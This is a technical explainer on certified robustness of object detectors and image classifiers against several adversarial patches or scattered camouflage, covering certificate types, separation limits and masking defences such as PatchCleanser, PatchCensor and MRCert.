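# Certifying Object Detectors Against Multiple Patches and Distributed Camouflage

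## What a patch certificate for an object detector guarantees

A patch certificate is a mathematical proof that an attacker who can put anything in a bounded part of a given image still cannot change an image-recognition model's output in some stated way. Most published certificates assume that the attacker controls one compact region, so they may not cover an attacker who uses several patches or scatters stickers or netting over a vehicle.

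An object detector takes an image and returns a list of bounding boxes. Each box has four coordinates that define a rectangle, a class label such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The user sets a confidence threshold and discards boxes that score below it. Researchers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by hand. A predicted box counts as correct if its label matches and it overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct.

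An adversarial patch is a compact image region whose pixels an attacker may set to any value to make a model fail. Outside the lab it is usually printed, for example on a sticker or a T-shirt. A hiding attack uses a patch to make a detector miss an object that is present. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, treat hiding as the most basic threat to a detector, since a car that mislabels a pedestrian as a cyclist can still brake, but one that misses the pedestrian will not. They cite earlier experiments in which a patch well away from the objects still hid them, which is possible because detectors also use an object's surroundings. An appearing attack instead makes a detector report an object that does not exist.

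### Why researchers wanted proofs

The first defences against patches were heuristics. Local Gradient Smoothing damps the parts of an image where neighbouring pixels change sharply, as they tend to in patches. Digital Watermarking finds dense clusters of pixels that strongly affect the classifier's loss and blanks them out. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) tested both on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a 42×42 patch that covered about 2% of the image. Against a standard attack, accuracy was 78% with smoothing and 56% with watermarking. When the attacker took the defence into account while optimising the patch, accuracy fell to 14% and 13%, even though the attacker could only use the corners of the image.

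An attack experiment gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, because someone may later find a stronger attack against which the model does much worse. A certificate gives a lower bound that holds against every attack in a defined class, including attacks nobody has thought of yet and attacks by someone who knows the model and the defence completely.

Heuristic defences have since improved, but many remain vulnerable. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked nine heuristic and two certified defences for detectors, and found that attackers who tailor the patch to the defence can still get past many of the heuristic ones, though a few held up fairly well. The paper attributes the robustness of one of these, PAD, to its reliance on a large segmentation model through which it is hard to compute useful gradients. This hinders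 current attack methods but does not guarantee that later ones will fail.

Heuristic defences are still worth considering, because the best one beat both certified defences against a known attack in the same benchmark. The test used one patch from an attack method called T-SEA and a YOLOv3 detector looking for people. The best heuristic defence reached an average precision (a summary of precision across recall levels) of 87.4, compared with 69.2 for the better certified defence and 32.2 for the undefended detector. A certificate doesn't ensure a higher score on known attacks, but the guaranteed part of the score cannot collapse when the attacker changes tactics.

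### The attacker, written formally

Every guarantee of this kind starts from a description of what the attacker may do. Let x be the clean image. Let r be a grid of the same size that holds 0 at each pixel the attacker controls and 1 everywhere else. The attacked image x′ is then

x′ = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x″

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and x″ is any image whatever. Outside the region, x′ equals x. Inside it, the attacker has a free hand.

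The region set R contains every region r the attacker may choose. It fixes the number of patches, their shape and size, and where they can go. A single 32×32 square fits in 385 × 385 positions on a 416×416 image, so R has about 148,000 members. Each region allows too many pixel patterns to check every attacked image. A certificate instead covers the regions one at a time, using an argument that holds for any pixel values inside the region.

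A certificate for a square patch also covers any shape that fits inside the square, even one not listed in the certificate, because the attacker does not have to use the whole region. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) notes that a guarantee against a square with 1% of the image's pixels also holds for the circle inside it, which has about 0.79%. The formal attacker is also stronger than a real one in some respects. Real patches have to survive printing and bad light, which the equation leaves out, so an object may fail certification even if no printed patch could hide it.

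### Recovery and alert certificates

For an image classifier, which returns one label per image, a recovery certificate proves that the defended model gives the correct label on every attacked image that R permits. An alert certificate is weaker, proving only that on every such image the model either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. The literature calls this "certified detection", meaning the detection of attacks rather than objects. Under the definition in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), it ensures that the defence catches all harmful patched versions of a certified image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), which presents a masking defence for classifiers, points out that an attacker can force a model that relies on alarms to raise them constantly, which is a serious failure in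 a driverless car with nobody to take the wheel.

With detectors, the certificate attaches to an object. One street scene may contain three certified cars and two pedestrians with no guarantee at all. "Found" also means less than one might suppose. DetectorGuard, the first certified defence for detectors, issues alert certificates: for a certified object, the system either detects at least part of it or raises an alarm. ObjectSeeker issues recovery certificates, with no alarm available. It guarantees some output box b′ with the right class for which

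|b ∩ b′| / |b| > T

where b is the true box and T is a threshold between 0 and 1. The quantity on the left, intersection over area (IoA), is the share of the true box that the output box covers. The main ObjectSeeker results set T to 0, so a box that touches a sliver of the object satisfies the guarantee.

A box that fills the entire image also satisfies the IoA criterion, with a score of 1. Xiang and colleagues use this to show that, under IoA, the two kinds of certificate are interchangeable in theory. A recovery defence is already an alert defence that never raises an alarm. An alert defence becomes a recovery defence if each alarm is replaced with image-sized boxes, one for every class. Each certified object is then covered by a box of the right class, so the proof still holds. In practice the two still differ a great deal, because a false alarm on a clean image would now produce many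 useless boxes.

IoU is a stricter test because it penalises oversized boxes. A variant of ObjectSeeker certifies an IoU above 0.5, but only when the patch is far from the object. With the detector YOLOR, it certified 48.3% of objects on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. The ordinary version, with T at 0, certified 58.9% for far patches.

### Certified accuracy, certified recall and patch position

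Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier classifies correctly with a certificate. PatchCleanser reached 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels, placed anywhere in the image, and 83.9% accuracy on clean images. No attacker limited to one such patch can push accuracy on the test images below 62.1%.

Certified recall is the share of real objects whose detection is certified. It changes with the detector's confidence threshold, so both detector papers report it at a fixed clean recall, which is the share of objects the system finds when there is no attack. They fix clean recall at 80% for PASCAL VOC and 60% for MS COCO, a harder dataset with 80 classes.

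The figure also depends heavily on where the patch may go. ObjectSeeker divides the possibilities as follows:

- In the far-patch case, the gap between patch and object is more than 10% of the image's height and width.
- In the over-patch case, at least one attacked pixel lies inside the object's bounding box.
- The close-patch case takes in all remaining positions.

With YOLOR on PASCAL VOC and one square patch covering 1% of the pixels, certified recall was 58.9% for patches far from the object, 46.7% for close ones and 18.0% for patches over it. DetectorGuard defines these categories differently. It measures distance on the model's internal feature map and counts a patch as "over" only when it lies entirely on the object, so the figures in the two original papers are not directly comparable.

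For an attacker who can reach the target, the relevant figure is certified recall against over-patches. Xiang and colleagues found that it was identical to certified recall against all patch positions together, which makes over-patches the hardest case. This is partly because a patch can completely cover an object smaller than itself, leaving nothing to detect. In their test images, 9.7% of PASCAL VOC objects and 47.2% of MS COCO objects are smaller than the 1% patch.

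### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the patches in its region set. If the proof assumes a 32×32 square and the attacker uses a 40×40 one, the guarantee no longer applies, though the attack may still fail. ObjectSeeker is a partial exception because the deployed defence needs no advance knowledge of the patch's size or shape, although the proof does. The ObjectSeeker paper states that certification against an attacker of unknown and unbounded ability is impossible.

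Both detector certificates cover only hiding attacks, so an attacker could still make the detector report a nonexistent pedestrian and cause a car to brake. As an empirical defence, Xiang and Mittal suggest running a patch-resistant classifier on each reported box and discarding those it labels as background. ObjectSeeker also certifies the class label, but DetectorGuard does not.

Researchers compute certified accuracy and certified recall on clean test images with known labels, so these percentages do not guarantee correct results on any particular image in deployment. Images from a street camera come without true labels and may already contain a patch. The PatchCleanser paper says that it does not aim to guarantee robustness or correctness for individual images in the wild.

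*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual masking certificate for classifiers cannot simply be run on an attacked image. The check requires the model to give the same label to the input and to every copy of it with parts blanked out. If the clean image would have passed and an attacker has since fooled the model, one of the copies blanks out the patch and restores the original label. That label differs from the one the model gives the attacked image, so the check fails. MRCert adds further rounds of masking for inputs that look attacked, and reaches 35.1% certified accuracy on attacked ImageNet images with a 16-pixel patch. It applies to classifiers and assumes one patch.

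### One patch, K patches, distributed elements

The single-patch assumption dates back to the first certified patch defence, which Chiang and colleagues published in 2020. Their method tracks the range of values each part of a small classifier could take as one patch moves over every position in the image. Unless they noted otherwise, they assumed a square patch of prescribed size.

Later papers kept the single-patch assumption and stated it openly. PatchCleanser introduces its threat model with the words "An open research question: one single square patch at any image location". DetectorGuard likewise calls provable defence against one patch an unsolved problem, and gives that as the reason for studying it. ObjectSeeker does not require the patch to be square or its size to be known, but its defender still assumes that "there might be one patch on the input image". All three papers discuss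 multiple patches as an extension, with small experiments.

The convention has lasted even though certified methods now exist for classification, detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel), as *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) describes. Zheng and colleagues still describe certified defences as limited by a patch size and number fixed in advance. MRCert assumes one contiguous square by default, and *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) also builds its masks for a single square.

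Xiang and Mittal defend the convention by arguing that patches far from an object have little effect on whether a detector finds it, so a sensible attacker will bunch several patches near the target, where one larger patch could contain them all. This is reasonable for two stickers side by side, but the argument weakens as the patches spread out, because the single patch needed to contain them grows until it hides the object.

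With one patch, the region set R contains every position of a single compact region. If the attacker may place K separate patches, R contains every combination of K such regions, and the attacker can coordinate what goes into all of them. Distributed elements are many separate pieces on or around one target, such as stickers, net fragments or painted panels. Their outlines may be irregular, and their positions may depend on how the material hangs or where a panel is.

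The attacker equation also covers multiple patches and distributed camouflage without any change, because the zeros in r don't have to touch. It is hard, though, to define an R that includes the real object and is still small enough to prove something about. For example, camouflage netting with wide gaps may leave most of a truck's pixels clean, but the smallest single square that contains every strand would cover the whole truck.

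## How several patches change the problem for any defence

### Counting the places patches can go

If a patch of fixed size has N possible positions in an image, K patches have N^K combinations of positions, or about N^K / K! if the patches are interchangeable. In the ObjectSeeker paper, Xiang and colleagues put the number of position pairs in a 600×1000 image above 10^11, so they certified against only a sample.

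The problem gets much harder with more patches. Take a 640×640 image of a vehicle 200 pixels wide and 120 tall, and assume for simplicity that the vehicle fills its bounding box. The vehicle has eight 20×20 stickers on it, in two rows of four. Measured from its top-left corner, the stickers' left edges are at x = 15, 65, 115 and 165, and their top edges are at y = 20 and 80. Together they cover 0.78% of the image and 13% of the vehicle.

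A single sticker of this size has 621 × 621 = 385,641 possible positions in the image. If the attacker can put all eight stickers anywhere, there are about 10^40 arrangements. If the stickers have to stay on the vehicle, each has 18,281 positions and there are still about 3 × 10^29 arrangements.

A large number of possible patch positions doesn't rule out a proof, because one check can cover many of them. A 40×40 mask hides a 20×20 sticker in any of 441 positions. PatchCleanser's default 36 masks cover every position of a patch in a 224×224 image, about 40,000 positions for a 24×24 patch. Grouping positions this way makes N much smaller, but the defender still has to consider combinations of groups, so the work grows exponentially with K.

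A certificate against K patches also covers any smaller number, because an attacker with three patches can leave one of them unchanged. The share of images that a given defence certifies can therefore only fall or stay the same as K rises.

### When two clean images are too close

There is also a limit that more computation cannot remove. It follows from the definitions of the attacker and the certificates, so no experiment is needed to establish it.

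For patches of a fixed size and shape, let d(a, b) be the smallest number of patches that together cover every pixel where images a and b differ. An attacker with K patches can turn a into any image within distance K. Now suppose that a and b are clean images with different correct labels, and that d(a, b) is at most 2K.

1. Choose 2K patch regions that contain all the differences between a and b, and split them into two groups of K.
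2. Start with a and copy b's pixels into the first group of regions. Call the result c.
3. Image c differs from a only inside the first group, so an attacker with K patches can make c out of a.
4. Image c also differs from b only inside the second group, because a and b agree outside the 2K regions and c already has b's pixels in the first group. The attacker can therefore make c out of b as well.
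5. The defended model receives c and returns one label. If that label is right for a, it is wrong for b.

At most one of the two images can have a recovery certificate against K patches. A larger model or better training would not help, because the attacker can turn either one into the same image c. Randomness doesn't help much either, because the probabilities of returning the two labels for c add up to at most 1, so they cannot both be above one half.

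A defence can therefore have recovery certificates against K patches for all clean images only if images with different labels are at least 2K + 1 patches apart. In principle, this distance is also enough, because a defence could return the label of the clean image that is the fewest patches away from its input. An attacked version of a clean image *a* is within K patches of *a*. If it were also within K patches of a clean image *b* with another label, *a* and *b* would be at most 2K patches apart, which the assumption excludes.

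Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this second half in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. If classes are at least 2r apart under any metric, some classifier is perfectly accurate and keeps its answer under every change of size up to r. Their classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. Patches come in whole numbers, so a distance of 2K is too small and the condition needs 2K + 1.

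For an alert certificate, the images can be closer together. If d(a, b) is at most K, the attacker can turn a into b. An alert certificate for a then requires the model to respond to b with a's label or an alarm. But b is also a clean image, so the model should give it b's label without an alarm. Both images can therefore have alert certificates only if they are at least K + 1 patches apart. That distance is again enough in principle, because a defence could raise an alarm on everything that isn't a clean image.

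Neither of these ideal defences is practical, because both require a list of every clean image that could ever occur. They do show that 2K + 1 and K + 1 are the exact thresholds.

### The same limits in error-correcting codes

These numbers also appear in error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can detect or correct errors. A simple code sends each bit three times, as 000 or 111. If one bit flips and 000 becomes 001, the receiver can correct it because 000 is still the nearest valid message. If two bits flip and 000 becomes 011, the receiver can detect the error, but the nearest valid message is now 111, so correcting it would give the wrong answer. In general, if any two valid messages differ in at least D places, the code can detect up to D − 1 errors or correct up to half that many, rounded down.

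In the comparison with error-correcting codes, clean images correspond to valid messages and patches to errors. A patch resembles what coding theorists call a burst, which is damage confined to one short stretch of a message. The main difference is that engineers design valid messages to differ from one another in many places, and nobody can do that with photographs.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that, for any metric, an alert defence that works up to distance ε yields a recovery defence that works up to ε/2, and the reverse also holds. Tramèr left patches out because researchers usually measure a patch by its number of contiguous pixels, which isn't a metric. Changing a small square in one corner of an image and then another in the opposite corner takes two small steps, but a single patch containing both changes has to be as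 large as the image, so the triangle inequality fails.

Counting patches of a fixed size avoids this problem. If m patches contain the differences between a and b, and n patches contain those between b and c, then m + n patches are enough for a and c. Tramèr's construction therefore carries over, and an alert defence with certificates against 2K patches can be turned into a recovery defence against K:

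- If the alert defence accepts the input, return its label.
- If it raises an alarm, try every way of repainting K patches until it accepts the image, and return the label it gives then.

The search always succeeds, because one of the repaintings restores the original image. Any other image it accepts is within 2K patches of the original, so the alert certificate guarantees that the label is right. But a single 20×20 colour patch has about 10^2,890 possible fillings, so nobody could run this recovery defence in practice.

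The factor of two also appears in working defences. Tramèr compared certified defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly. The best certified classifier had a guarantee for 39% of images when pixel values could change by up to 4/255 of their range. A certified alert defence reached 37% at 8/255, twice the budget. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. These attacks are quite different from patches, but the match suggests that alert defences gain roughly what the theory allows.

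PatchCleanser, a masking defence, checks every combination of 2K masks before it certifies an image against K patches. A related doubling occurs when the input may already contain a patch, because an attacker who adds another produces an image two patches away from the clean original. Zhou and colleagues found that guaranteeing a certificate for every one-patch version of a clean image requires the same condition that an existing masking defence needs against two patches.

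Tramèr's result also helps check claims. Of 14 published alert defences without certificates, 12 had reported results that would imply a recovery classifier far better than any known at the time. Most of them had been tested only against fixed attacks. A patch defence deserves the same suspicion if it reports excellent alert results against 2K patches while the best recovery defences do poorly against K.

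### How often the limit matters

The limit hardly matters for two unrelated photographs, because they differ almost everywhere and turning one into the other takes enough patches to cover the whole image. Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four standard image sets, using the largest change to any single pixel value as the distance. Apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, the distance between classes was much larger than the attack sizes researchers usually study. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different labels were 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a typical attack size of 0.031.

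Current patch defences fail well below the limit. Zhou and colleagues report that two leading recovery defences, one based on masking and one on voting, could not certify any 224×224 image against two patches of 48×48 pixels. Covering such an image takes 25 patches of that size, and recovery from two requires a separation of only five. Unless the subject of the photograph is small, these failures come from the methods, and a better defence could in principle do more.

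Object detection is different, because two clean images can differ in only one small place. For example, one image might show a street with a distant pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 60 tall, and another the same street with nobody there. If nothing else has changed, six 20×20 patches cover every difference. With three patches, an attacker could paint empty road over half the pedestrian in the first image, or add the other half of the pedestrian to the second, and produce exactly the same image. No defence can be right in both cases. With six patches, the attacker can erase the pedestrian completely, and the detector then can't even raise an alarm unless it also raises alarms on ordinary empty streets.

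In the ObjectSeeker paper, Xiang and colleagues call the problem meaningless if a patch hides the whole object. *PatchCensor* (2021), which certifies transformer-based image classifiers, notes that recovering the right prediction may be impossible when a patch hides the critical part of the image. The two-image argument shows that recovery can fail even when the patches can cover only half of what distinguishes the two scenes.

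Where the patches may go matters as much as how many there are. If the attacker must keep well away from the pedestrian, no number of patches can turn the street with the pedestrian into the street without one, so the separation argument puts no limit on certifying that the pedestrian is there.

### Why a guarantee against hiding needs less separation

The pedestrian example assumed that the detector has to get everything right under attack, including not reporting people who aren't there. The argument changes for the detector certificates described earlier because they cover only hiding attacks, so a false box on an attacked image doesn't break the guarantee.

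In the image with half a pedestrian, a hiding certificate for the first street requires the detector to report a pedestrian, and no certificate for the empty street forbids it. The detector can therefore report a pedestrian and satisfy every guarantee it has, even though the box is false if the attacker began with the empty street. The conflict that blocks recovery at a distance of 2K does not arise here.

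A conflict remains at a distance of K. If the attacker can erase the pedestrian, the attacked image is identical to the clean image of the empty street. The certificate would require a pedestrian box on that image, so the detector would be wrong on an unattacked photograph. A hiding certificate therefore needs a separation of K + 1, the same as an alert certificate, if the detector must be right on clean images but may report false boxes on attacked ones. This fits the earlier point that alert and recovery certificates for detectors are interchangeable under IoA.

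Using IoU instead doesn't change the threshold. Image-sized boxes would no longer work, but a detector could list a tight box for every object in every clean image within K patches of its input. Xiang and colleagues compare robust detection to list decoding, in which a receiver returns several candidate messages and succeeds if the right one is among them. List decoders can tolerate more errors than decoders that must return a single message.

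Precision can be low under attack because many of the listed boxes may be false. If the guarantee must also exclude false boxes, the required separation rises back to 2K + 1. A hiding certificate against several patches is easier to get than a classifier's recovery certificate, partly because it guarantees less.

### One large region can stand in for many small ones

Defenders can sometimes avoid large K by certifying a single region that contains all the patches. A certificate for a region covers any set of stickers, strips or threads that fits inside it, however many there are, because an attacker who controls the whole region could leave the gaps untouched.

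PatchCleanser uses the same rule to deal with unknown shapes. Xiang and colleagues wanted a guarantee against any rectangle with up to 1% of the pixels in a 224×224 image, which allows thousands of shapes from 1×224 to 22×22. They proved that every one of them fits inside one of just six rectangles:

- 5×224
- 12×83
- 23×38
- 39×20
- 84×12
- 224×5

A rectangle 15 pixels high, for example, can be at most 33 wide, so it fits inside the 23×38 one. Protecting against all six lowered certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images to 49.8%, from 68.2% for a 1% square alone.

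For the eight stickers on the vehicle, the smallest rectangle that contains them all is 170 by 80 pixels. It covers 57% of the vehicle, over four times as much as the stickers do. More than three quarters of its pixels are clean, but a certificate for the rectangle has to assume that the attacker controls those too. The defender can reduce the waste by using several smaller regions, at the cost of a larger K:

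| Regions in the certificate | K | Pixels under attack | Share of vehicle | Arrangements in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 170×80 box around all the stickers | 1 | 13,600 | 57% | about 3 × 10^5 |
| One 170×20 strip for each row | 2 | 6,800 | 28% | about 4 × 10^10 |
| One 70×20 strip for each pair of neighbours | 4 | 5,600 | 23% | about 7 × 10^20 |
| One 20×20 square for each sticker | 8 | 3,200 | 13% | about 10^40 |

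Going from one region to two looks like the best trade-off here, since it halves the area under attack. After that, each doubling of K saves little area and roughly squares the number of arrangements. The last column assumes that the regions can go anywhere. A defender who knows exactly where the stickers are could list only that layout and keep the count tiny, but the certificate would then give no guarantee against an attacker who moves a sticker outside the listed regions.

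Many published certificates allow only square patches, so a single patch that contains a wide, flat layout like this one must be much larger than a rectangular one. The smallest square that contains all eight stickers is 170 pixels on a side. It is taller than the vehicle and can cover 85% of it, leaving a strip 30 pixels wide.

The square also makes the separation limit a constraint. The scene with the vehicle and the same scene without it are 60 sticker-sized patches apart, because it takes that many to cover the vehicle, and recovery from eight stickers requires a separation of only 17. Two 170×170 squares are enough to cover the vehicle, but recovery from one such square requires a separation of three. No defence could therefore have recovery certificates for both scenes against the square if those certificates also exclude false boxes. A hiding certificate remains possible in principle,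 because one square cannot cover the whole vehicle.

Certification against the 170×80 box also covers the eight stickers inside it. If the vehicle fails that certification, the stickers might still be unable to hide it, since they leave 87% of its pixels clean. But those pixels lie around and between the stickers, and the largest sticker-free rectangle on the vehicle is the band between the two rows, 200 pixels wide and 40 tall. A defence that has to recognise the vehicle from a single clean rectangle could use at most a third of it.

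## Masking image classifiers against several patches

Blanking out the patch removes the attacker's pixels, and an ordinary classifier can then work from the rest of the image. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser tries every mask in a fixed list and compares the resulting labels. It changes only the input, so it works with any image classifier. It performs best with a vision transformer (ViT), a network that splits the image into small square blocks and learns how they relate.

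### Building the mask set

For every position the patch could take, the mask set needs at least one mask that hides the patch completely. PatchCleanser uses a mask larger than the patch and moves it across the image in steps. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least

m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. The first mask then hides any patch that starts between pixel 0 and pixel s − 1. A patch that starts at pixel s falls under the second mask, which starts there too, and so on across the image.

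The user chooses how many masks to place along each side, and the formula gives their size. For a 224×224 image and a 32×32 patch, which covers 2% of the pixels, six masks per side need a step of 33 pixels, so each mask is 64 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back to end at the image's edge. Doing the same vertically gives 36 masks. Each hides 8% of the image, four times the area of the patch.

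### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser processes an image in three steps:

1. Run the classifier on each of the 36 masked copies. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, find the most common label and take each mask that produced a different one. Keep that mask on, add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and run the classifier again. If all 36 results match the dissenting label, return it. Otherwise discard it.
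3. If no dissenting label survives, return the most common label from the first round.

Xiang and colleagues give an example in which a patch on a photograph of a dog makes the classifier predict "cat" for most of the masked copies. The classifier labels one copy "dog" and another "fox". The mask on the "dog" copy hides the patch, so the label stays "dog" whatever the second mask hides. The patch is still visible in the "fox" copy, and the label changes when a second mask hides it, so PatchCleanser discards "fox" and returns "dog".

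The certificate depends on a condition called two-mask correctness. The classifier must give the right label to the clean image under every pair of masks from the set, including pairs that use the same mask twice. If it does, no patch in the region set can make PatchCleanser return a wrong label, because each step rules it out:

- **Step 1.** A wrong label here would mean that all 36 copies were wrong. But one mask hides the patch, and that copy is identical to a masked copy of the clean image, which the classifier gets right.
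- **Step 2.** A wrong label would have to survive all 36 second masks. One of them hides the patch, leaving the clean image with two masks on it, and the classifier gets that right as well.
- **Step 3.** If the most common label is wrong, the mask that hides the patch produced a dissenting label, and that label is right. Every second mask then lands on an image with no attacked pixels, so all 36 results agree and step 2 would already have returned the right label.

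The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier behaves when any part of the patch is visible, so it holds no matter how the attacker designs the patch. To certify an image, the defender checks 36 copies with one mask and 630 with two different masks, 666 in all.

### From one patch to K patches

The proof works for any number of patches, provided the mask set covers every region in the region set. For K patches, Xiang and colleagues therefore treat each combination of K masks as a single mask. At least one combination hides all K patches, and the same two rounds still work. The second round adds K more masks to the first K, so the certificate requires the correct label under every combination of 2K masks, which is the masking version of the 2K separation limit.

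Combinations may repeat a mask, because one mask can hide two neighbouring patches. With 36 masks, there are C(35 + r, r) ways to choose r of them with repeats.

| Patches (K) | First round: combinations of K masks | Certificate: combinations of 2K masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 666 |
| 2 | 666 | 82,251 |
| 3 | 8,436 | 4,496,388 |
| 4 | 82,251 | about 145 million |
| 8 | about 145 million | about 7 trillion |

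Some of these combinations give the same image, because applying a mask twice is the same as applying it once. Skipping duplicates reduces the number of images needed to 2.4 million for the three-patch certificate and 41 million for the first round with eight patches, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

According to Zhou and colleagues, PatchCleanser needs 38 to 40 hours to certify the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. If the time grows in proportion to the counts in the table, certifying against two patches would take about 200 days, and three about 30 years. The real total would be lower because certification can stop at an image's first wrong label, but every image that passes needs the full number of predictions.

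Running the defence usually takes less computation than certifying it. A clean image normally passes the first round, so the middle column gives the usual number of images to classify. An attacker can make the first-round labels disagree and send the image to the second round, which in the worst case requires classifying all the images counted in the last column. Xiang and colleagues offer a faster alternative, challenger masking. It takes two masks whose labels disagree, applies both at once, and drops the mask whose label doesn't match the new prediction. The method runs at most one challenge for each first-round mask, so the worst case for two patches falls from 82,251 images to about 1,300. Certified accuracy and certification time stay the same, but clean accuracy drops slightly because the method accepts a dissenting label on less evidence.

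Using more masks can also hide more of the image from the classifier. For 2% patches, two masks can hide 16% of the image, four can hide 33% and six can hide 49%. Eight patches need sixteen masks, and sixteen of the 36 can hide all but 3.5% of the image, leaving only lines two pixels wide. No classifier could identify the subject from those lines, so at this patch size the certificate would fail for essentially every image, even with unlimited computing power.

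### What a second patch costs in accuracy

Xiang and colleagues tested the extension with two square patches, each covering 1% of the image, on 500 random images from each of three datasets. ImageNette, one of the three, is a set of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart.

| Certified accuracy | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1% patch | 68.2% | 96.6% | 92.6% |
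| One 2% patch | 63.2% | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Two 1% patches | 45.8% | 89.2% | 76.6% |

Doubling the area of a single patch lowers certified accuracy on ImageNet by 5 points, and splitting that doubled area into two patches lowers it by another 17. The second drop is well outside the margin of error, which is about 4 points either way with 500 images. Much of it comes from the masks hiding more of the image. Two masks sized for a 2% patch hide at most 16% of the image, while four masks sized for 1% patches can hide 24%. The classifier must also label the image correctly under far more mask combinations, and a single wrong label voids the certificate.

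The two-patch defence barely reduces clean accuracy, which was 83.8% on ImageNet, because clean images rarely cause a disagreement in the first round. Its certified accuracy against two patches was 45.8%, well above the 26.0% that the best earlier defence achieved against one 2% patch.

Certification takes less computation if the defender knows that the patches will be close together. PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of ImageNet images against one 64×64 patch, about the same as against two small patches anywhere in the image. The single-patch certificate covers any number of stickers that fit inside a 64-pixel square, and it takes 666 masked images instead of 82,251. The advantage disappears as the stickers spread out and need a larger square to cover them. Against one 112×112 patch, a quarter of the image, PatchCleanser certified 20.5% of images.

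Masking also extends to classifiers that list every kind of object in a scene, a task closer to detection. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and runs PatchCleanser on each one. On MS COCO, with a single 2% patch, the defended model had an average precision of 85.3 on clean images and a certified average precision of 41.8. The method keeps whatever guarantee the underlying defence gives, so in principle it can handle several patches, but the experiments used one.

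Jacob and colleagues raise the certified figure to 44.9 with an argument that works only for a single patch. Suppose a patch in the bottom left corner of a scene can hide the dog and the bicycle, and a patch near the top can hide the people. None of the three classes can be certified alone, but one patch can't be in both places, so at least one class is always still detected. An attacker with two patches can use both places at once, so the extra guarantee no longer holds.

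### Alarms need half as many masks

An alert certificate needs only one round of masking. *Minority Reports*, a 2020 defence, slides a mask over the image and raises an alarm if the classifier's predictions on the masked copies disagree. According to *PatchCensor*, the mask is two pixels larger than the patch and moves one pixel at a time. For a 224×224 image with a 32×32 patch, this means running the classifier 36,481 times.

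PatchCensor cuts this number by using a vision transformer, which divides the image into blocks of 16×16 pixels. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most three blocks in each direction, so PatchCensor hides a square of three by three blocks at a time by keeping the rest of the network from using them. This takes 144 runs. If every run gives the same label as the full image, PatchCensor accepts the label, and otherwise it raises an alarm.

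Suppose the clean image passes the check with the right label, and an attacker then adds a patch. One of the runs ignores every block the patch touches, so it still gives the right label. If the attacked image also passes, all its labels must be right. Otherwise, the alarm goes off. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, PatchCensor reports a certified accuracy of 67.1% in its text and 69.4% in its results table, both higher than PatchCleanser's 62.1% for recovery. HiCert, from the 2025 paper by Zhou, Wei and colleagues that supplied the earlier definition of an alert certificate, extends the approach to some images whose masked copies do not all get the same label.

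PatchCensor covers one region, but its argument extends to K patches if each run hides K regions. For two patches, Zhou and colleagues use two masks to detect an attack and four to recover from it. The middle column of the table above therefore gives the computation needed for an alert certificate against K patches, and the last column gives the computation needed for recovery.

An alert certificate against two patches requires the right label under every pair of masks, which is the same condition PatchCleanser uses to certify recovery from one patch. In its published results, PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of ImageNet images against one 2% patch, so those images would also have alert certificates against two separate 2% patches. Checking for an attack would take 666 runs of the defended model per image.

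The drawback of alert defences is that they raise false alarms. Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports and PatchCleanser with the same masks against a 2% patch on ImageNet. Minority Reports has a setting that controls how readily it raises an alarm, and its certified accuracy reached 74.3% at best. When they tuned it to match PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of about 84%, its certified accuracy was around 60%, no better than PatchCleanser's. The weaker guarantee therefore brought no gain against one patch at matched clean accuracy. With several patches, alert defences' lower computation may matter more than accuracy.

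### Inputs that may already contain a patch

MRCert, the 2026 defence from Zhou and colleagues, can also certify inputs that already contain a patch. Its prediction must then hold if a second patch is added, so the defence has to handle two patches.

Setting PatchCleanser up for two patches doesn't solve this, because its check would still fail on any successfully attacked image. MRCert instead chooses its test according to how many patches the input seems to contain:

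1. If every copy with two masks has the same label as the unmasked input, return that label. The input looks clean.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask after which any two further masks leave the label unchanged. If there is one, return its label. The input looks as if it has one patch.
3. Otherwise, look for two masks after which any two further masks leave the label unchanged, and return that label. The input looks as if it has two patches.
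4. If nothing works, return the label of the unmasked input.

The second case adds two further masks because the first mask might hide neither patch when the input has two. One further mask can then hide only one of them, and the other might be enough to keep the wrong label. With two further masks, one pair hides both patches, which restores the right label and shows that the first mask missed them.

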